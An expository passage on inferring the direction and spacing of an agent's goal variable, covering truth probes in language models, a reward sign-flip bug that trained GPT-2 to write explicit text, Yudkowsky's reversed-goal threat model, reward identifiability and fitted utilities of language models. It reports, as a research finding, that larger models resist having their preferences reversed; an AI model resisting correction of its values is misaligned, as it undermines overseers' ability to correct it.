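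### How labels fix the direction

One reliable label is enough to settle the direction of one variable. If somebody at the depot confirms that one day had more deliveries than another, the observer checks which day has the higher recovered value. If it is the day with more deliveries, the recovered value always rises with the number of deliveries, because the relationship is strictly monotone.

For a feature of the world, the observer must also settle a second sign, which is whether the person wants more of that feature. Getting both signs wrong does no harm because the errors cancel. Asking which of two outcomes the person prefers would settle both signs at once, but only if the preference runs in the same direction throughout. Someone who wants exactly 4 parcels will prefer 4 to 9, and a machine that infers from this that fewer is better will deliver none.

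With k variables of unknown direction, there are 2ᵏ combinations of directions. Three variables, such as parcels, fuel saved and the driver's rest, have 8 combinations, and ten variables have 1,024. Each variable needs its own label giving its direction, and the labels must be very reliable because a wrong one reverses the whole variable. If each label is independently 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Taking the majority of three labels for each variable raises this to 75%, and using single labels that are 99% reliable raises it to 90%.

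The observer also can't tell from a single label whether they have found the right variable, because one of the two directions will always agree with the label, even if the variable is unrelated to the goal. They need more labels to detect that mistake.

### Finding truth without knowing which end is true

Researchers met both problems when they looked for a representation of truth inside language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on human labels or on what the model writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, assigns each version a probability of being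 true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from 50-50. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the first term is 0 and the second is 0.01. A probe that assigns 0.1 and 0.9 gets the same score, so the score can't be used to distinguish a detector of truths from a detector of falsehoods.

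Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each of its two answers taken as "true" in turn, and reported the higher accuracy. The average over five models was 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards particular answers. Choosing the better direction adds little to the reported accuracy. On a test set of 400 questions, the usual size in their study, it would raise the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 52%. But using the probe still requires knowing which answer means "true".

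Burns and colleagues pointed out that conjunctions could in principle settle this without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the group containing such sentences must be the false one. A bare ranking has no such asymmetry, since its reverse is an equally good ranking. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted the method to order items such as countries by size. One of their training objectives requires any two items to differ by a minimum margin but doesn't specify which should be higher. They treated an order and its reverse as the same result, reversing the predicted order whenever that improved the score. Their probes thus recover a ranking without a direction, as in the theorems about hidden variables.

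Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, called using labels to choose the direction "truth-disambiguation". If the probe agrees with the labels on more than half the questions, the researcher keeps its direction, and otherwise reverses it. A larger problem than direction is that the probe may detect something other than truth. They proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe detects that property and gets a perfect score on the training objective. In one experiment they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Reversing the direction leaves accuracy at 50%, so the researchers could tell from the labels that these probes had found the wrong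 variable.

### What researchers do now

Later methods mostly get the direction from a few labels or from the meaning of words. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the start. It averages a model's activations for correct answers and for incorrect ones, then checks which average a new answer's activations are closer to. On GPT-2, a small, early language model, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the performance of the full dataset. Performance here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse. Methods without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62.

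Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measures how much the labels contribute. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one sentence's activations from the other's, and finds the main axis along which these differences lie. Swapping the sentences in a pair multiplies the difference by −1, which doesn't move the axis, so scrambling every label would give the same axis. The labels add one bit of information, which end of the axis is true, although whoever wrote the pairs already had to know that the two sentences differ in truth.

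The direction set by one labelled pair may not hold in new cases, because the recovered variable may stop tracking the same quantity. An axis that Vicidomini fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all of those backwards. An axis fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) checks for this kind of reversal by comparing a statement with its opposite twice, once with "Yes" after each and once with "No", and requiring both comparisons to favour the same statement.

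Another language model can also supply the direction. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, look for the main axes along which a model's answers to one prompt vary in style. The sign of each axis is mathematically arbitrary. They push the model's activations towards each end of an axis. A second model then reads the resulting texts, names the quality that differs, such as formality, and decides which text has more of it. In 75.6% of ratings, people judged the name accurate for the texts at the two ends.

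*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) appears to get the direction from the wording of the task. Its method searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. One example includes the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse. Swapping all the labels would create no contradiction, but the model gives "True" a higher probability for the first claim because it has learned what "harmless" means. Accuracy dropped only moderately when the search began with all the labels wrong. On a test of common misconceptions, the method reached 90.9%, while contrast-consistent search reached 63.0% even when scored using the better of its two directions.

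Words can set a direction only if the model already associates them with the right concept. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing. An observer who has recovered an unnamed goal variable has a similar problem, because they have no word to give the model until somebody works out what the variable measures.

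### A reversed reward in practice

A sign error at OpenAI shows what can happen when a trained system pursues a reversed goal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Training then maximized r − β × KL, the average reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

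While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't give the faulty formula, but their description makes sense if the reversed reward was the whole objective, including the penalty.

Reversing the whole objective gives −r + β × KL, which rewards the model for moving away from natural text. The best policy is then to write a single response that combines a low reward with a very low probability under the original model, and gibberish does this very well. Continuations are 24 tokens long, and some strings of that length would give a KL of at least 260, whereas normal training for positive text aimed for 10.

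If the bug also reversed the penalty inside the objective, the objective became r + β × KL before the overall reversal and −r − β × KL after it. The overall reversal therefore corrected the penalty's sign but reversed the reward's. Training then pushed the model toward the lowest-reward text that its original version might plausibly have written. In the earlier example of three equally likely delivery plans, with β = 1, the same error on the square-root scale would lower the average from 4.3 parcels to about 0.8.

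Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. This rule put such text at the bottom of the scale to keep the model from writing it. The reversed model was trained toward the bottom of the scale, so it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeler could halt training.

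### Whether a system should represent the worst outcomes

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that designers should plan for such errors by controlling the information a system has about bad outcomes. Yudkowsky calls an outcome worse than human extinction a hyperexistential catastrophe. Most goals that an AI might acquire by accident would lead at worst to extinction, because very few goals specify suffering. But a system with a complete and accurate representation of human values contains all the information needed to find the outcomes people would most want to avoid, and a single reversed sign would make it pursue them. Someone trying to extort something from the system could also threaten to bring about those outcomes.

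The designers could try to guard against a reversed goal by adding a decoy, a harmless event ranked below everything else, such as a particular meaningless string appearing on a piece of paper. A reversed system would then fill the universe with such paper. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail in a system that can redesign itself. A system with the correct sign would see that the event is a danger only because its own goal mentions it, and would leave the decoy out of its successor.

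Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to build early systems for limited tasks and never give them a full account of human values. If they learn from labelled examples, the labelers should give death and anything worse than death the same label, "bad". This replaces a strictly increasing scale with one that is flat at the bottom. A system with the sign reversed would then score outcomes worse than death no higher than death itself, though it could still cause them by accident. The drawback is that a system with the correct sign would also score them equally, so it would not try to make a terrible outcome less terrible.

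The argument covers only these extreme cases. Yudkowsky accepts that any system powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe is also close to one that would cause extinction, so designers can't avoid this closeness. A calculator that answers 34 is one sign error away from answering −34, but nobody worries about this because people make sure the error doesn't happen.

Some researchers reply that a reversed goal is an ordinary bug, with effects so obvious that careful programmers would notice it and turn the system off. They argue that a system that learned from scratch under a reversed reward would behave badly or fail to learn at all, long before it could hide anything.

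This is persuasive for a system that acquires its abilities and its goal together. But developers of language models usually add the goal to a model that is already capable, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Their case partly supports the reply, because anyone who read the output could see the problem, but the run finished before anybody looked. A partial reversal would also be harder to spot than a complete one. If an agent has the right sign for parcels and fuel but the wrong one for the driver's rest, its delivery figures will look excellent while it exhausts the driver. The reply therefore makes a complete and lasting reversal look unlikely, but is less reassuring about one wrong sign among many.

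### What lies at the bottom of the scale

How much harm a reversal does depends on the lowest outcome the system can reach. For the parcel count this is zero, so a reversed delivery agent stays idle. The depot loses its business, but the agent has no reason to do anything worse. Because people can suffer, the lowest level of human welfare is worse than the absence of welfare, and a machine that minimized welfare would have to put a lot of effort into making people suffer.

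The risk-averse AI that Thornley and MacAskill propose shows the same contrast within a single utility function. If its variable is wealth, which here can't fall below zero, the reversed AI wants only to be penniless. But if the variable can go below zero, as when the AI dislikes red paperclips, the original AI's utility falls faster and faster as they accumulate, so the reversed AI wants each further red paperclip more than the last. With α at 0.01, it would value a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips as much as 177 for certain. The reversed AI would therefore give up a good deal for a tiny chance of a large disaster, because of the same curve that makes the original AI extremely careful about disasters.

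Researchers can examine what a reward model scores lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open-source reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer had very different lowest-ranked tokens. In one, these were mainly slurs and words for violence and abuse, so reversing the scores would reward cruelty. In the other, they were mostly fragments of computer code, so reversing the scores would mostly reward nonsense.

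The lowest-ranked tokens in both models also included ordinary words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to how often such words appear in rejected training examples. The bottom of a learned scale may therefore contain things that nobody considers bad. Christian and colleagues also found that many tokens scored badly as answers to both "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever". Tokens that score badly for "best" are often poor answers to either question, so a system that minimizes that score will not necessarily find what people consider worst.

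## Whether observed choices can supply the missing scale

Finding the spacing of a goal variable's values takes more evidence than finding its direction, which a few labels can settle. An observer who can offer an agent any gamble can measure the agent's utility with the standard gamble. Most observers have less evidence, such as recordings of the agent's behavior or records of which of two results somebody preferred.

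### When a source of data is good enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several such sources reveal about a reward function. They treat a source as a function f that takes the true reward function R and returns everything an observer could learn from unlimited data of that kind. A use of the reward is another function g, which might return the best policy. The source is good enough for the use if any two reward functions that an observer couldn't distinguish from the data give the same result in that use, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

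Their agent moves between states, and the reward for each step can depend on the starting state, the action and the resulting state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. A fragment is any finite stretch of steps, including an empty one, whose return is zero.

Their results involve two ways of changing a reward function. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. These additions cancel along a trajectory, so the return changes only by −Φ of the first state. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

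| Source of data | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The unit, and in some environments every zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least the unit, and shaping that adds one constant to every return | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Yes |
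| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping that adds one constant to every return | Yes |
| Comparisons of gambles over trajectories | The unit, and shaping that adds one constant to every return | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an agent that sometimes errs | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect agent | Every change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |

None of the sources reveals the reward for steps that can't happen. The row for noiseless trajectory comparisons gives only a lower limit, because Skalse and colleagues did not find the exact class.

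A zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of all the step rewards and leaves a reward of zero at zero. The zero matters because comparing one step with a fragment that has no steps shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero. Taking the square root of each parcel count is such a transformation, and so is replacing 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 1 and 1,000. Adding 10 to every reward is not, because it changes a reward of zero to 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except for impossible steps, a noiseless ranking of fragments determines the rewards at least up to a zero-preserving monotonic transformation.

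Sometimes it leaves far fewer transformations open. In one of their examples, an agent can repeat either of two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns as much as taking the second once, and a transformation preserves this tie only if it multiplies both rewards by the same number. The ranking then supplies a scale, as a litre of fuel did for the agent that traded fuel for parcels.

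A depot where the agent chooses only one route has no such ties. Suppose the safe route always delivers 4 parcels, the risky route delivers 9 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, and then the work ends. Error-free comparisons of these results show that 9 is better than 4, that 4 is better than 0, and that delivering 0 is as good as not starting. Both the true count and its square root fit these comparisons, but the risky route, which averages 5.4 parcels, is better on the true count and worse on the square root. The comparisons are therefore not enough to choose a route, although they would be if each route had a certain result.

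Demonstrations fail in a different way. An observer who sees a perfect agent take the risky route can copy it, but learns only that its average reward is higher. If the agent sometimes errs in a known way, the observer can also learn that the two averages differ by 1.4. But a reward of 5 for 9 parcels and 6 for none also gives the risky route an average of 5.4, so the observer may not even learn how the outcomes rank.

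This does no harm until the environment changes. If the chance of 9 parcels rises to 90%, the risky route's true average rises to 8.1, but the average calculated from the wrong reward falls to 5.1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action's probabilities change, data with this ambiguity put no limit on the average reward a learner might assign to the action. The result assumes that the reward can vary with the action's outcome, as it must when the outcome is the number of parcels.

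They also proved that two data sources with different ambiguities rule out more reward functions together than either does alone. In the depot, the noiseless ranking would rule out the reward that gives 5 for 9 parcels and 6 for none, and the demonstrations would rule out the square root.

Gambles are the most direct source of a scale, but the observer has to know what probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed finding an event that the agent treats as equally likely to happen or not. If the agent never cares which of two prizes comes with the event happening and which with it not happening, the agent must give the event a probability of one half. Baccelli and Mongin describe how Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried this in an experiment published in 1957. Coins and ordinary dice didn't work, because participants preferred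 heads to tails, or odd numbers to even ones, so the researchers used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They then measured the utility of gaining or losing a few cents, but couldn't tell from the data whether people maximize expected utility.

### How inconsistent choices reveal a scale

Noisy comparisons leave less open than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes contains information about the size of the gap. An observer who knows the probability P of choosing x over y can run the Bradley-Terry model backwards to get the gap:

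u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P)).

The quantity ln(P/(1 − P)) is the log odds of the choice, and β measures how consistent the agent is. The table shows the model applied to two agents that both prefer more parcels.

| Agent | Chooses 4 over 0 | Chooses 9 over 4 | Chooses 9 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count, β = 0.25 | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Square root, β = 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 82% |

For the true-count agent, the first two log odds are 1 and 1.25, so the step from 4 to 9 is 5/4 as large as the step from 0 to 4. For the square-root agent, they are 1 and 0.5, so the second step is half as large as the first. The observer needs β only to fix the unit. The last column is a check, because the log odds for 9 over 0 must equal the sum of the other two.

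Even when the model is right, the observer needs about 700 comparisons of each pair to distinguish the true-count agent's 73% from its 78% by two standard errors. The task is harder if the agent is more consistent. If β were 5, the true-count agent would choose 0 over 4 about twice in a billion trials, so in practice the observer would see only a ranking.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In its modern form, each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, and the agent chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. If the variations are independent and follow normal distributions,

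P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is the same for every outcome, this gives almost the same scale as Bradley-Terry. Applied to the true-count agent's frequencies, it makes the second step 1.24 times as large as the first.

If each outcome can have its own σ, the three frequencies no longer determine the scale. A choice near 50-50 may then mean that two outcomes are close in value or that the value of one of them varies a lot. Thurstone's model can fit the true-count agent's three frequencies exactly with a second step anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.3 times the size of the first, so the frequencies don't determine which step is larger. More outcomes help because pairs soon outnumber the means and standard deviations to be estimated. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs and only 1,000 quantities to estimate.

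### Trusting only the order of the frequencies

An observer who doubts the exact formula may still trust that a larger utility gap makes a choice more lopsided. Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that this can be enough to recover a cardinal scale. One condition is that if an agent chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, it also chooses a over c at least as often as b over d. This must hold if choice frequencies have the same order as utility differences, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) and u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d) are the same inequality rearranged. The options must also be rich enough that every intermediate frequency belongs to some pair. There is then a utility function whose differences have the same order as the frequencies, and it is unique up to positive affine transforms.

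With only three outcomes, the order of the frequencies shows which step in utility is larger, whatever the shape of the noise curve. The true-count agent's 78% exceeds its 73%, so its second step is larger. With a continuous range of amounts, the observer can find the amount that the agent chooses over 0 as often as it chooses 9 over that amount. This amount is halfway between 0 and 9 in utility, which is 4.5 parcels for the true-count agent and 2.25 for the square-root agent. Repeated halving gives the rest of the scale.

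The uniqueness has a condition that is easy to overlook. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to positive affine transforms only for a given form of representation. We could instead represent the same frequencies by ratios of the numbers v = e^(βu), which gives

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

For the true-count agent, the values of v are 1, 2.7 and 9.5, so the second step is nearly four times the first, but the predictions are identical. Choice frequencies therefore supply a scale only if we already assume that they reflect differences in utility. Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether Suppes, who worked on this kind of choice, thought that those differences also measure strength of preference.

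Choices between exchanges can supply the scale without noise or gambles. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), Suppes and Winet gave conditions under which comparisons of differences determine a utility function up to a linear transformation. In their example, someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. In the parcel case, an agent delivering 0 parcels in the north and 4 in the south could raise the north to 4 or the south to 9. This is the choice between (4, 4) and (0, 9), so it relies on the same independence assumption as other tradeoffs.

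### When the noise model is wrong

Suppose an agent choosing between 0, 4 and 9 parcels, two options at a time, picks the larger number 90% of the time, however large the gap. The log odds are then 2.2 for every pair, whether the agent presses the wrong button one time in ten or wants fewer parcels one time in ten. The Bradley-Terry model requires the log odds for 9 over 0 to be the sum of those for 4 over 0 and 9 over 4, so its best fit predicts 96% for 9 over 0 and 84% for each of the other two pairs. This fit puts 4 parcels exactly halfway between 0 and 9 whether the agent's utility is the true count or its square root, so the scale comes entirely from the model's formula.

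An observer who compared the three frequencies would notice this error. The error is harder to detect when people reject a trivial fault as reliably as a serious one, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice. Debreu's weaker assumption also fails in this case, because even the order of the frequencies no longer matches the order of the gaps.

If each pair appears only once in the data, there are no choice frequencies to use. Suppose an observer sees one choice of 4 over 0, one of 9 over 4 and one of 9 over 0. Widening both the gap between the fitted values of 0 and 4 and the gap between those of 4 and 9 always raises the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to these choices, so no finite scale fits best. Any values that a fitting program returns depend on when it stops or on a penalty for large values. Learning from similar pairs helps only if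 they are similar in the relevant way.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other forms would not reveal a scale. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the same problem for demonstrations. Most methods assume that the demonstrator is neutral about risk and discounts the future exponentially, but people often violate both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward does not solve this problem.

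### Evidence for a ranking in language models

Language models can answer thousands of forced choices, so researchers have begun to fit utilities to their answers. The best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It presented each pair in both orders and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and standard deviation for each event.

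Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance that choices among three random events formed a cycle, which violates transitivity, fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately as models grew. To measure this, the researchers converted each predicted probability into a predicted winner, the event with the higher mean utility. Any increasing transform of the means predicts the same winners, so this result supports a ranking but not a scale. The paper describes a utility function over sure outcomes as unique only up to monotonic transformations.

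They also trained linear probes to predict each event's mean and standard deviation from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about how the model ranks an event before it has seen the alternative. It doesn't show that the activations use Thurstone's spacing, because the probes are again scored on whether they predict which event the model chooses.

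A ranking is also enough for the study's most widely discussed result, that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. Applying the same increasing transform to all the utilities leaves exchange rates unchanged, as in Hicks and Allen's theory of demand. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to each good, but this matters mainly for amounts they didn't ask about.

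Models' choices are less consistent in stricter tests where the options are moral principles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of short scenarios, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, and no model's choices did so in all 12 sets. The model also followed its ranking decisively, with probabilities of at least 90%, in only 8 of the 60. Moral dilemmas are probably more evenly balanced than random pairs from a varied list, which would explain some of the difference from the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*.

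Indecision is useful for recovering a scale if it reflects how close two options are. But the researchers also tested a model in which choices come from several different rankings, each used some of the time. If so, a 70% frequency measures how often the model uses a ranking that favours the option, not how much better the option is.

### Evidence for a scale

The best evidence for a scale in *Utility Engineering* comes from gambles. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' choices to fit a utility to each gamble, then compared it with the gamble's expected utility. The two were closer in larger models. They found the same trend for events with unstated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average utility of individual candidates winning.

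This test could have failed even if the ranking was right. Suppose an agent's choice frequencies put sure outcomes on the square-root scale, but it ranks gambles by their average parcel count. It would find an even chance of 0 or 9 parcels as good as a sure 4.5, which puts the gamble at about 2.1 on the scale, while the average of its outcomes' square roots is 1.5. Close agreement between these two figures is therefore evidence that choice frequencies and gambles give roughly the same scale. The evidence is limited because the study reports a trend in the average error, and many slightly different curves would produce a modest error.

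Other results in the study use the scale without testing it. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity. They also report that larger models are more opposed to having their strong preferences reversed, where strength is the gap between two fitted utilities. An increasing transform of the utilities could change both measures, so these findings depend on Thurstone's model being right about the sizes of the gaps, whereas a comparison of rankings would not.

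Fitted gaps can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted the same kind of utilities before and after training models on invented documents that gave them quirks, such as a concern for animal welfare. They measured decisiveness, which is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 100 if every choice is certain. Qwen3-14B's decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4. For a pair with average decisiveness, the choice split went from about 83–17 to 67–33, which reduces the fitted gap by more than half if the standard deviations stay fixed. Nutter and colleagues treat this as damage to the coherence of the model's preferences. The damage would change only the unit if it shrank every gap by the same factor, but otherwise it would change the relative spacing too.

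Developers can set some of the noise themselves. A language model picks its next token with probabilities that depend on each token's score and on a setting called temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies random utility theory, the family that includes Thurstone's model, to these choices. For a model that answers immediately, halving the temperature doubles the log odds. This would raise the true-count agent's 73% and 78% to 88% and 92%, but the ratio between the steps would stay the same. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so its choices reveal only a ranking.

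Choices between gambles avoid some of these problems if they obey the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of language models obeyed them in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that reasoned before answering did so more often than the same kinds of model without reasoning, which often failed basic requirements. The researchers therefore estimated utilities only for reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-4B.

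They assumed that utility is a power of money, x^ρ, and that the probability of choosing the gamble follows a logistic curve. For Qwen3-4B, ρ was close to 1, and the model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. This supports a scale for sums of money, since an agent whose utility is the square root of money would switch much later. The logistic assumption matters little when the switch is so sharp, because the switching point determines the scale. The power assumption matters more, because it describes all of the model's preferences with one number and can't reveal a utility curve of another shape.

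The scale also changed easily. Qwen3-4B stopped gambling altogether when a prompt told it to feel fear, and adding a "fear" vector to its activations gradually lowered ρ. A utility function fitted to a model's choices may therefore describe the model only under a particular prompt and set of activations. Even without steering, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. An expected-utility agent would do this only if it were pessimistic about the unknown chance.

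*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that some axioms, including continuity, rule nothing out when the set of options is finite. So no finite list of questions can refute continuity on its own, although the proof that utility is unique relies on it. The paper also describes how researchers constructed sequences of trades that extract value from language models. A model that accepts such a sequence has no stable ranking of those options, and so no utility scale for them.

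### Whether the ranking motivates anything

A utility that predicts a model's answers to forced choices might have no influence on anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first fitted each model's utilities for lives saved in different religious groups, countries and animal species, and for various government policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never less than 88.9%.

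The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text. The main test used 8,400 pairs.

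| Comparison | How often the first text won, excluding ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-utility outcome had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The models could therefore do better, and the judges could detect the improvement. The result for harmful causes shows that models don't simply ignore what their work will fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and didn't use the models' fitted utilities to choose them. Models may respond to harm because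 of that training and may have no general tendency to work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the fitted utility had some influence outside forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions still asked for a choice, whereas Zhou and Ackerman asked the model to write and offered the outcome as a reward. The two results are compatible if a model uses its ranking when asked for a preference and other rules when doing a task. On the view that a goal is a variable together with the rule that uses it, the fitted utility would then be part of a goal for choosing between described outcomes, but not part of one for writing essays.

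The experiment tested only the ranking, since it compared outcomes from the top and bottom of each list. If high-utility outcomes had improved the work, researchers could have tested whether larger fitted gaps produced larger improvements. That would have checked the scale against something other than more choices. But top and bottom outcomes produced no reliable difference in the work, so researchers have no effect to compare with the gaps.
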